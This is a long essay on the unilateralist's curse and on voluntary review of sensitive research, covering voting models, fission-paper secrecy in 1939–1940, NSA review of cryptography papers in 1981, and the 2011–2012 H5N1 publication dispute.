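Someone who is alone with an idea does not face the curse and has a 15.9% chance of wrongly publishing it in the example above. But they seldom know that they are alone. Lewis and colleagues report that after the mousepox paper, stories circulated of researchers who had got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. A later discoverer would find nothing on the subject and might conclude that nobody had considered it.

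Other people may find the idea later, and if each decides alone, the formula for P applies to them just as it does to simultaneous discoverers. A committee that kept a record of its refusals could tell a fifth discoverer that four others had already agreed to stay silent, which would be useful evidence. But the first discoverer's silence achieves little if later discoverers never consult the committee.

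Consulting a committee spreads the idea, because the members have to learn it to judge it. Bostrom and colleagues mention the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that uranium fission might allow an enormous explosion. He told nobody until the war began, then told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

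A committee should therefore not be too large. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 1% chance of leaking an idea that the committee has decided to withhold. The chance that an idea with V = −1 gets out, through a wrong vote or a leak, is 16.7% with one member and 7.9% with five, but 9.3% with nine. Going from five members to nine increases the risk of a leak by more than it reduces the risk of a wrong vote.

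Secrecy also limits who can vote. A ballot of everyone who could publish leaves out the many others whom publication would affect, but in the HIV example nobody can ask the public without revealing the discovery. The 2013 paper suggests that the experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they understood the discovery. However, the experts would probably imagine many of the outsiders agreeing with them.

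**Vetoes reverse the curse.** If every member can block release, the most pessimistic member decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in the opposite direction, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In the table, requiring unanimity blocks beneficial ideas exactly as often as individual action releases harmful ones. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis 2020) applies this to online forums. An author who publishes against everyone's advice is acting alone, and so is a member of a pre-reading board who censors a post the other members think is fine. A commenter replied that the board could vote.

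Having several independent committees could cause either problem. If an author needs approval from all of them, each has a veto. If the author can keep applying until one approves, the most optimistic committee decides.

The model assumes no self-interest, which shows that the curse does not depend on it. But real authors want credit, and real reviewers may want to protect an institution or a field. An author who stands to gain from publication will release harmful ideas even more often, which strengthens the case for outside review. But self-interested reviewers can also use the argument as an excuse, and Davis became suspicious of it after seeing people invoke it to justify censorship. The 2013 paper accepts that conformity can help groups that ought to fail, such as a criminal cartel that would collapse if each boss followed his own judgement.

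Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, is a stronger counterexample to group decisions. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed releasing them, so they would have voted to keep them secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that a wider electorate, including the American public, might have voted for release. A committee made up only of people who already hold secrets is likely to wrongly withhold information of this kind.

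### Irreversible release and lasting silence

A committee can reconsider a refusal but not a release, which is the main reason to think that a wrongful release does more harm than a wrongful refusal. If a refusal lasts only until the committee next reviews the case, the only loss is from the delay, and the voting calculation favours requiring four or five votes to release.

But reopening cases has its own danger. Suppose the committee reconsiders a harmful idea every year, with new members whose errors are independent of their predecessors'. A majority has a 3.1% chance of wrongly releasing it each time, so the chance of release within ten years is 27%. This recreates the unilateralist's curse, because each review is another chance for a mistaken release, just as each additional person would be. The committee can avoid this by reopening a case only when the facts have changed, for example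 because someone has developed a vaccine or published the same result elsewhere.

Withholding a paper can also do permanent harm, because publishing it later cannot undo deaths it might have prevented. Lewis and colleagues warn that secrecy can hamper the response to an emergency and make accidents more likely, since well-meaning people cannot avoid a danger they don't know about. The Australian government accepted publication of the mousepox experiment in large part because another group might otherwise have added a similar immune-system gene to a contagious virus without realising that this could make the virus far more dangerous. Some experts also credited the mousepox paper with encouraging work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough.

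The comparison therefore depends on what happens during the delay. If a private warning to a few people is enough, refusing publication does little harm. But if any of a thousand laboratories might repeat an accident, a private warning cannot reach them all, and the harm from refusing may be no easier to undo than the harm from publishing.

### Whether acting alone has usually been good

Bostrom and colleagues raise the serious objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. In the 2013 paper, they admit that their principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and they call this embarrassing for their argument.

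Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember the rebels who succeeded and forget those who failed. Or earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful counterweight. If so, lifting the curse makes sense only where this deference has weakened, as they think it has in science, which now rewards originality and being first. The 2013 paper adds that humanity may have been lucky. The outcomes of many discoveries might all have depended on a single bet that science would turn out well, so a long run of successes would be weaker evidence than it seems.

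*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, denies that the pressure to conform has weakened much. Dissenters still risk lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions, and most people defer to their group anyway. The post argues that a general principle of conformity would add to this pressure and slow progress everywhere. It accepts that caution is right for a subject like weapons technology, but says that people in that field already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. On this view, defenders of secrecy should answer critics with an argument about a specific harm instead of a general warning against acting alone.

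This is a good reason for a committee to explain what harm it expects, at least to the author. It is less convincing as evidence that the dangers are well understood. Esvelt complains that scientists usually discuss safety only after a hazardous result has appeared. He suggests that experts from several fields, with no conflicts of interest, review some plans in confidence before work begins. Such reviewers might have advised the horsepox team to test the virus as a vaccine without saying how it was obtained.

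Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse matters in most of life, because institutions already catch many individual mistakes. A researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, since later trials exist to detect them. An entrepreneur whose idea everyone else rejects will probably fail, but society gains from letting many such people try.

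Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention where these safeguards are missing: in poorly regulated areas, with new technologies, and when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster. For example, researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous defended their experiments with internal reviews and reviews by others with similar priorities, but those methods had developed for ordinary research risks. Extreme disasters are also so rare that people have little evidence about them and have to rely on theories, and their estimates differ widely. In the model, larger errors lead more people to mistake a harmful release for a good one.

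## Voluntary review of fission papers in 1940 and of cryptography papers in 1981

In 1939 nuclear physicists had just learned that uranium nuclei can split, and with very little evidence to go on, they disagreed about whether anyone could use this to make a bomb. No law prevented them from publishing. A few tried to persuade their colleagues to withhold results voluntarily and failed, but in 1940 American physicists agreed to let a committee review their papers. American cryptographers, who design and break codes, got a looser arrangement in 1981.

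### Szilard's attempt to stop publication

According to the historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, proposed in 1935, years before the discovery of fission, that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his method for releasing nuclear energy would not work, and at that point they were right. They also disliked secrecy, and his patent on the idea made them suspect that he wanted to make money.

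Fission made the danger more plausible. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if the nucleus releases neutrons as it splits, those can split more nuclei. Whether this chain reaction keeps going depends on how many neutrons each fission releases, so Szilard particularly wanted to keep that number secret. By then he was in New York, where Enrico Fermi was the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's answer to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi wanted to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume that it would happen and prepare for it.

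On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. He said physicists might need to stop publishing and that he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

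The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then urged Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to delay printing. When news of the French paper arrived, he argued that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. They left the decision to George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia.

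Meanwhile, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to the French. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, but the journals would not print them until everyone was confident that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that physicists could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to cooperate. A group in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and the organisers recruited John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper.

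Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his group expected someone to break the agreement, which was unprecedented and which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have seemed more convincing. If others published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts could circulate in four countries without reaching Germany and the Soviet Union. They had also learned of an American press report that seemed to give away the main result, but it actually concerned neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction.

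Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5). Their paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which soon began supporting research.

Any group that could measure the number could defeat the plan by publishing it. This is the unilateralist's curse, and competition made it worse. If Joliot published, groups that had kept quiet would lose credit for the discovery without hiding anything from Germany, so any group that expected a rival to publish had a reason to publish first. The French believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, so the two groups might have been able to keep the number secret for a while.

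Szilard thought Columbia should stay silent even after the French had published. He reasoned that Columbia's physicists could read Joliot's results but Joliot could not read theirs, so Joliot would eventually have to withhold his results too. Pegram was not willing to risk staying silent.

### The Breit committee

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

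Until then Szilard had to persuade authors one at a time. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a nuclear reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner did not realise that he had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication by implying that an official secrecy effort was already under way.

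This worked only if authors happened to contact Szilard. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process described in Turner's paper. They had not connected their work with fission, so they had no reason to ask anyone whether it was dangerous. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a more systematic method. He belonged to a division of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, and proposed that it control publication. The official account of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), dates this proposal to April 1940, while Weart places it around the beginning of June. The Council set up a nine-member Reference Committee, chaired by the Princeton mathematician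 Luther Eisenhart, for all research of possible military interest. Uranium papers went to a subcommittee of six physicists and chemists: Breit (chairman), Beams, Briggs, Pegram, Urey and Wigner.

The procedure was simple:

1. Breit wrote to journal editors and asked them to submit papers on fission before printing them.
2. An editor who doubted whether to publish a paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart.
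3. Breit usually posted it to every member of the subcommittee for comment.
4. He told the editor the outcome. If the paper was sensitive, only a limited number of researchers could see it.

In *Gregory Breit* (Weart, 1975), a telephone interview, Breit recalled describing the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He consulted people he trusted, without waiting for official clearance. He gave Szilard, the physicist who had thought about the problem longest, no formal role because some people were prejudiced against him.

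The editors agreed to the plan, and within a few weeks Breit's group controlled American publication on fission. It cleared some papers as harmless and withheld others. Neither Weart nor Smyth gives the number withheld. Smyth reports that referrals soon fell almost to zero because most physicists had moved into war work, so the committee probably did most of its work early on. The arrangement was still formally in place in June 1945.

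### Preserving priority

Scientists usually get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, so a physicist who kept quiet could lose the credit to someone less careful. Under Weisskopf's plan, authors would still submit papers as usual, and the journal's record would show who had made the discovery first, even if the journal didn't print the paper for years.

Breit kept this idea and added that he expected to publish the papers eventually, perhaps as a book, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Glenn Seaborg's group did something similar after discovering plutonium in December 1940. As *Inference* (2021) recounts, the group sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war.

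A dated manuscript can establish priority just as well as the hash in the Bad I.D.E.A. scheme, and reviewers can also read it. But the author has to wait for credit, perhaps indefinitely if the subject remains secret. In 1945 Smyth was still only hoping that the authors could publish at least some of their papers.

Delaying publication harms young researchers most. Szilard persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard had suggested a special fund to supplement the salaries of physicists who gave up publication before establishing their reputations, but the government's uranium committee did not act on his secrecy proposals.

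### What the silence hid and what it revealed

The most important withheld result may have been a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and in 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon was suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept it secret after Pegram asked too. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

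This success came from Pegram's decision, not from Breit's committee. It also had a drawback, because British scientists and the French physicists who had escaped to Britain also thought carbon an unlikely choice, and under the 1939 plan they would have received the manuscript.

Foreign readers could also learn from the lack of papers. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes the physicist Herbert York on the views of Igor Golovin, a biographer of the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov. According to this account, the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery in the field helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. This evidence is third-hand and does not show how much the silence changed Soviet plans. Breit's group could make the gap less obvious by clearing harmless papers, but it could do little once most of the physicists had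 stopped writing papers.

### The dispute over cryptography

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had little competition in advanced cryptography. Then academics developed public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the recipient can decrypt it.

Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* describes the version that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced in 1977. In a toy example, the recipient chooses two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and recovers 4 as the remainder.

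The secret power is 7 because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can work this out. Rivest and his colleagues proposed primes of about 50 digits, whose product nobody could factor in a reasonable time with the methods then known. Progress on factoring, a basic problem in mathematics, could therefore make secret messages readable.

In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that presenting cryptography papers at a conference might break the law on arms exports. The NSA's director denied that the agency was behind the letter. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982) reports that the conference went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers to ensure legal support from their universities.

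The following year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

The NSA feared that open research would give foreign governments codes it could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, and help them attack American ones. But its legal position was weak, so it needed the researchers' cooperation. In 1978 the Justice Department advised that it was unconstitutional for the government to use the arms export rules to stop private researchers from disclosing their ideas. *Regulating Contested Reality*, in *Technology's Stories*, reports that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, complained in a public speech that the government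 had too little power over such research.

### The Study Group's voluntary scheme

At Inman's request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they felt unable to assess the need for secrecy without security clearances. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system. On 5 January 1981 the group approved a two-year trial of voluntary review.

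After consulting professional societies, the NSA would say which subjects interested it and invite authors to send it their papers when submitting them to journals. It would return each paper promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.

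Landau writes that the appeal committee's members would have high security clearances but that the NSA would not have to follow their advice. Authors and publishers could also ignore both the committee and the agency. An appeal could still help an author who suspected that the NSA was exaggerating, since three members whom the agency had not chosen would see its reasons.

Davida was the only member of the Study Group to dissent. He argued that nobody could easily separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real code systems, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one. He also thought that withholding results would damage research and that the public benefits of publication far outweighed the risks to the NSA. He advised the agency to stay ahead of everyone else. In July 1981 an advisory panel to the National Science Foundation also called the scheme unnecessary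 and likely to harm American research.

Few papers caused difficulty. Wallerstein counted about 46 submissions by 1982 and says the NSA saw security problems in two and resolved them to everyone's satisfaction. Landau, writing about two years after the scheme's approval, reports 35 submissions, with "minor changes" suggested for two. It is unclear why the totals differ.

People also disagreed about how well authors complied. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, says the scheme had failed and repeats the journalist James Bamford's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. This seems exaggerated. Wallerstein estimated that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so even 35 submissions would be more than a sixth of two years' output. However, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already sent the NSA all its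 cryptography results, so some of the submitted papers might have reached the agency anyway.

The scheme may have done harm that the low number of objections does not reflect, because that number leaves out work that people abandoned or never began. Pierce mentions one researcher who turned down a government grant because he feared NSA control. The scheme also did not satisfy the NSA, which worried that a paper containing a major breakthrough might slip through. Authors submitted papers to journals and to the NSA at the same time, so a dangerous paper could reach outside readers before the agency had finished reviewing it.

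Pierce reports that the NSA threatened to use stricter laws when researchers did not cooperate. But the voluntary scheme outlasted its two-year trial and seems never to have formally ended. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes it as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent long-term damage to academic research. By then the scheme was a minor courtesy between researchers and the agency, and had never become the thorough review the NSA had wanted.

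### Why physicists complied more fully

The war did much to win support for the 1940 plan. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Fission researchers in Britain, France and Germany had also stopped publishing, so Americans had less reason to fear losing credit to them. In 1981 the United States was at peace, and cryptographers in other countries could publish whatever an American withheld.

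Voluntary censorship can fail even in wartime. Pierce notes that a voluntary American press censorship scheme in the First World War largely failed because publications outside it printed the information. A similar scheme in the Second World War worked better after officials listed a narrow set of military subjects to avoid. Breit's review of fission papers also covered a fairly narrow subject, whereas cryptography is harder to delimit because a paper on pure mathematics might turn out to matter for codes.

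Both fields were small, which made review practical. Wallerstein says cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and he doubted that the arrangement would suit fields with many more papers. Breit worked through editors, so a paper might be reviewed even if its author had not noticed a danger, whereas the NSA relied mainly on authors to submit their own papers. The Association for Computing Machinery, the leading society for computer scientists, encouraged them to do so but did not check whether they had.

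Breit's promise of credit also made silence easier to accept. Wallerstein describes no similar promise to cryptographers whose papers the NSA might want to suppress. Quick review protected cryptographers whose papers were harmless, but those with a major discovery had more to lose by cooperating.

Physicists also had better reason than cryptographers to trust their reviewers. Breit's subcommittee consisted of fellow scientists who wanted the research to succeed and could explain the danger to one another. The NSA's job included breaking codes, so it might benefit if the public used weak ones. Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, recalls in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that colleagues warned him the agency would classify anything good he discovered.

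This suspicion had deepened in the 1970s, when the NSA advised on a national encryption standard and critics asked whether it had deliberately weakened the design. The final version did have a much shorter key than the original, which made it weaker. But according to the National Research Council's history, other changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened it against an attack that few people outside the agency then knew about. The NSA could not have explained those changes without revealing the attack, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether the agency was helping them.

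Companies also needed cryptographic knowledge to protect their data from thieves and eavesdroppers. Pierce cites an estimate that American banks moved about $400 billion a day by computer. Davida and others argued that poor commercial encryption endangered the country more than published research did. In 1972 and 1973, for example, Soviet eavesdropping on unencrypted calls to and from the US Department of Agriculture helped the Soviet Union buy record amounts of American grain.

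Fission had no such market in 1940, but the hope of one had already helped defeat Szilard's plan. Joliot's group wanted to publish first partly to raise money for nuclear power.

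## The US biosecurity board and the H5N1 flu papers, 2011 to 2012

In 2004 the US government set up a permanent committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), to advise it on biological research that someone could misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that two journals cut the details from two papers about bird flu. Just over three months later it reversed its position and recommended publishing them. The record of this case is unusually full, because the board published the reasons of both its majority and its minority, and one member's private complaint leaked to the press.

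### A board that could only advise

The idea for the board came from a committee of the US National Academies that met in 2002 and 2003 under Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a report for Congress, the committee wanted scientists and publishers to keep control of publication, and it proposed a national board to guide the review of worrying experiments.

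The Department of Health and Human Services created the board in March 2004 and gave it twelve tasks. Most were about general rules, such as how to recognise dual-use research, what to include in a code of conduct for scientists, and what national policy on publication should be. The board could also advise on particular experiments, but mainly when they raised a new or especially complicated problem.

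The health secretary appointed the board's voting members, up to 25 people from biology, law, security and related fields. Federal employees could not vote, but 15 parts of the government, including the intelligence agencies, could send representatives to join the discussions.

HHS's *Charter National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2012) says that the board provides advice "as requested", so it saw a paper only if the government asked it to. It also had less direct influence than Gregory Breit's committee on fission papers, which gave its decisions straight to editors. The biosecurity board advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, and health officials decided whether to pass the advice on to the journals, which could ignore it.

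### The 1918 flu virus

The board had been working for only a few months when the government first asked it about an unpublished result. In 2005 scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. They planned to describe the virus in *Science*, and *Nature* would print the last three pieces of its genetic sequence.

According to Shea, the health secretary consulted the board before the *Science* paper appeared. Its members agreed unanimously that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse. At the board's request, *Science* printed an editorial about the security implications in the same issue.

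Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published the paper whatever the board advised. He thought a government that wanted to stop a paper had to classify it. He and the board agreed about this paper, so the case did not test what would happen if a journal and the board disagreed.

### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that can kill people but does not spread easily between them. Until 2011 scientists did not know whether it could evolve to spread among mammals. Two NIH-funded teams then modified it so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread in people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to *Nature*.

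The government asked the board to review the papers in autumn 2011. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the members considered the main result an important warning, because it showed that H5N1 might be able to cause a pandemic. But they also thought the details would enable other people to make such a virus. Their first decision, in December, was to recommend that the journals publish the papers without those details.

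In Bostrom's terms, the board treated the papers as a data hazard rather than an idea hazard. It wanted the finding that H5N1 could adapt to mammals made public, but the details of how it could do so shared with only a few people.

The government accepted this advice, and both sides attacked it. CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* reports that some critics thought nobody should have done the experiments. Others argued that people who monitor wild flu viruses needed the full data, and that withholding it would endanger a new international agreement on sharing flu viruses.

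The World Health Organization (WHO) held its own meeting about the papers in Geneva in February 2012. The experts there favoured full publication, according to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Two expert groups had now given opposite advice on the same research within about two months, but they had considered different evidence. At the WHO meeting, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified several points about their results. The board had not had this information in December. Both authors then revised their papers.

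The meeting also led flu scientists to extend their voluntary 60-day pause on similar experiments. According to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012), the pause continued while American and Dutch officials reviewed the safety precautions that laboratories should take.

### The votes of 29 and 30 March 2012

The government asked the board to consider the revised papers at a closed meeting in late March. The members questioned the authors and heard from flu researchers, public health officials, journal editors and security specialists. They also received a classified briefing and unpublished information about how the virus was changing in the wild.

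The board's members voted unanimously for *Nature* to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They recommended, by 12 votes to 6, publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points. They added that he should leave out any further information that would help someone construct a highly dangerous H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between mammals.

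In a short statement after the meeting, the board supported unrestricted communication of information unless people could directly misuse it to create a significant and immediate risk to public health (NSABB, 2012). The fuller report in April changed "immediate" to "near-term" and added a second exception for information so dangerous that no possible benefit could justify the risk.

Under the first exception, a paper that only shortened a long and difficult weapons project might still qualify for publication. The board required strong evidence before withholding a paper. The argument that a wrongful release is harder to undo than a wrongful block supports a stricter rule that requires strong evidence before release.

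The majority gave three main reasons for changing the board's advice:

1. *The danger seemed smaller.* On the majority's reading, none of the modified viruses was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. Bruce Alberts, who by then edited *Science*, said that the revised paper would make clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it from one another. It had killed only animals that received extremely high doses directly.
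2. *The benefits seemed greater.* New information from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains, decide which vaccines to develop and judge how large their stockpiles should be. The board accepted that scientists still needed to confirm this.
3. *Secrecy could damage international cooperation.* Preparing for a pandemic depends on countries sharing information freely. The majority feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding results that could protect their people, including in places where H5N1 was already widespread.

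Outsiders could not fully check the second reason, because some of the evidence was unpublished. Fouchier told reporters that his paper and another study would explain part of it.

The majority also noted that both teams had worked under strict safety conditions. This mattered more for the safety of the experiments than for the safety of publishing them, since a reader who repeated them might not take the same precautions.

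The six dissenters disagreed with the majority about what Fouchier's paper showed. They thought his modified viruses spread between ferrets and appeared to be as dangerous as the original strain. If so, the paper contained information that someone could soon misuse. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used milder strains.

They also doubted that health officials would benefit soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, so looking for the published mutations could distract people from more important changes. And the existing monitoring system was too slow to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

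The 12–6 vote was a two-thirds majority. A four-fifths rule would have required 15 votes and blocked Fouchier's paper. The board did not need to choose a voting threshold in advance because its votes were only advisory, but officials treated the majority's view as the board's recommendation.

On 19 April 2012, NIH Director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board (Collins 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May. Fouchier's appeared in *Science* in June, after a separate dispute with the Dutch government.

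### Why redaction failed

The March vote does not show how many members had changed their minds about the danger. Maher reports that officials had effectively ruled out redaction because they judged it too difficult. The members had to choose between full publication and none. A member who still thought redaction was best might have voted either way.

Redaction was difficult mainly because the board still wanted vetted scientists and health officials around the world to see the details, and no system existed for sharing them selectively. The WHO experts concluded that nobody could devise such a system quickly, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012).

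National Security Decision Directive 189, the 1985 US directive that favours openness in fundamental research, names classification as the way to control such research if national security requires it. It provides no intermediate category for results that only some people may see.

Classification would have defeated the purpose of redaction by limiting the details to people with security clearances, when the board wanted to share them with health officials in many countries. The United States also could not make a laboratory in Rotterdam treat its results as classified. The journals could still have redacted the papers voluntarily, but the government had no suitable legal status for the details they removed.

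Export law was a further obstacle to sharing the details selectively. Governments restrict the export of some technical information as well as physical goods, and sending it to a colleague abroad can count as an export. CIDRAP News reports that people cited both American and Dutch rules as barriers. American export rules generally do not cover published information, so publishing the details could be legally simpler than sharing them with a select group.

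The Dutch government also decided that Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send the revised paper to *Science*. European rules exempt basic scientific research, and Fouchier argued that this exemption covered his work. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April 2012. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside because he already had the licence and so had nothing to gain from the case. This left open whether he had needed one.

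Fouchier's paper is therefore another example of the problem of multiple vetoes. The Dutch government could have blocked it by refusing the licence, even though the board, the US government and the WHO experts all thought *Science* should publish it.

All 18 voting members agreed that the world needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people. The board expected scientists to produce more dangerous findings very soon, so it urged the government to set up such a system quickly, though it recognised that this would raise difficult legal questions.

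### Osterholm's complaint

Michael Osterholm, who directed a centre for infectious disease research at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six dissenters. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official through whom the board reported to the government, and sent copies to the other members. He said that the agenda and the choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". Someone leaked the letter to journalists.

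Osterholm complained that the speakers included too many experts who did this kind of flu research and therefore had an interest in the decision. He said he had recommended several disinterested scientists with relevant knowledge, but nobody had invited them. Supporters of publication had argued that the data would help people monitor the virus, yet Osterholm said nobody directly involved in that monitoring was present. Maher adds that, according to an analysis by *Nature*, monitoring programmes would need other kinds of support before they could use the data.

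Osterholm also called the classified briefing incomplete and useless, although he thought it had influenced many members. He argued that removing redaction from the options had only postponed the problem. Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in his paper, and Osterholm thought it would raise the same questions when Fouchier came to publish it. The board's advice to leave certain additional information out of the paper may refer to this result, but Osterholm would not confirm this to CIDRAP News.

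He told Maher that he supported this kind of research, but he wanted disinterested experts from several fields to assess the risks and benefits.

Patterson denied that NIH had tried to steer the board. She wrote that officials were naturally interested in what the board would recommend but had no "right answer" in mind. She said that her office had received no suggestions for speakers from Osterholm, and that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful. NIH at first refused to give journalists her letter but released it after sharing it with Congress.

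The two letters contradict each other on whether Osterholm had suggested speakers, and neither the board's report nor the press accounts settle the question. The report shows that the members heard from others besides flu researchers, but it does not give the number of speakers from each group or specify whether any of the public health officials monitored flu outbreaks.

Osterholm's complaint would matter even if nobody intended to influence the result. NIH had paid for both studies and also managed the board that judged them. Its officials could have favoured publication without noticing, for example by turning first to flu experts they already funded.

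A one-sided list of speakers would also make the vote less informative. In the voting model based on Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, each member is right 84.1% of the time, independently of the others. A 12–6 vote leaves a margin of six, so the odds that publication is beneficial would be 5.3⁶, or about 22,000 to 1. No one should have been that confident about Fouchier's paper. The members had all heard the same speakers and briefing, so an error in either could have misled many of them at once.

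The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity* reports that the government dismissed eleven of the board's original members, including Osterholm, in July 2014. They had served for about nine years, so the dismissals may have been unrelated to the H5N1 dispute, but the board lost much of its experience of judging a real case.

### From reviewing papers to advising on policy

The board concluded from the H5N1 dispute that review should begin before a manuscript is finished. In its report, it called for scientists and officials to identify hazards early in a project and keep watching for them as the work continued. The government had just issued a similar policy in March 2012. The board also asked for guidance on experiments that make animal viruses more dangerous, because it expected other laboratories to attempt them.

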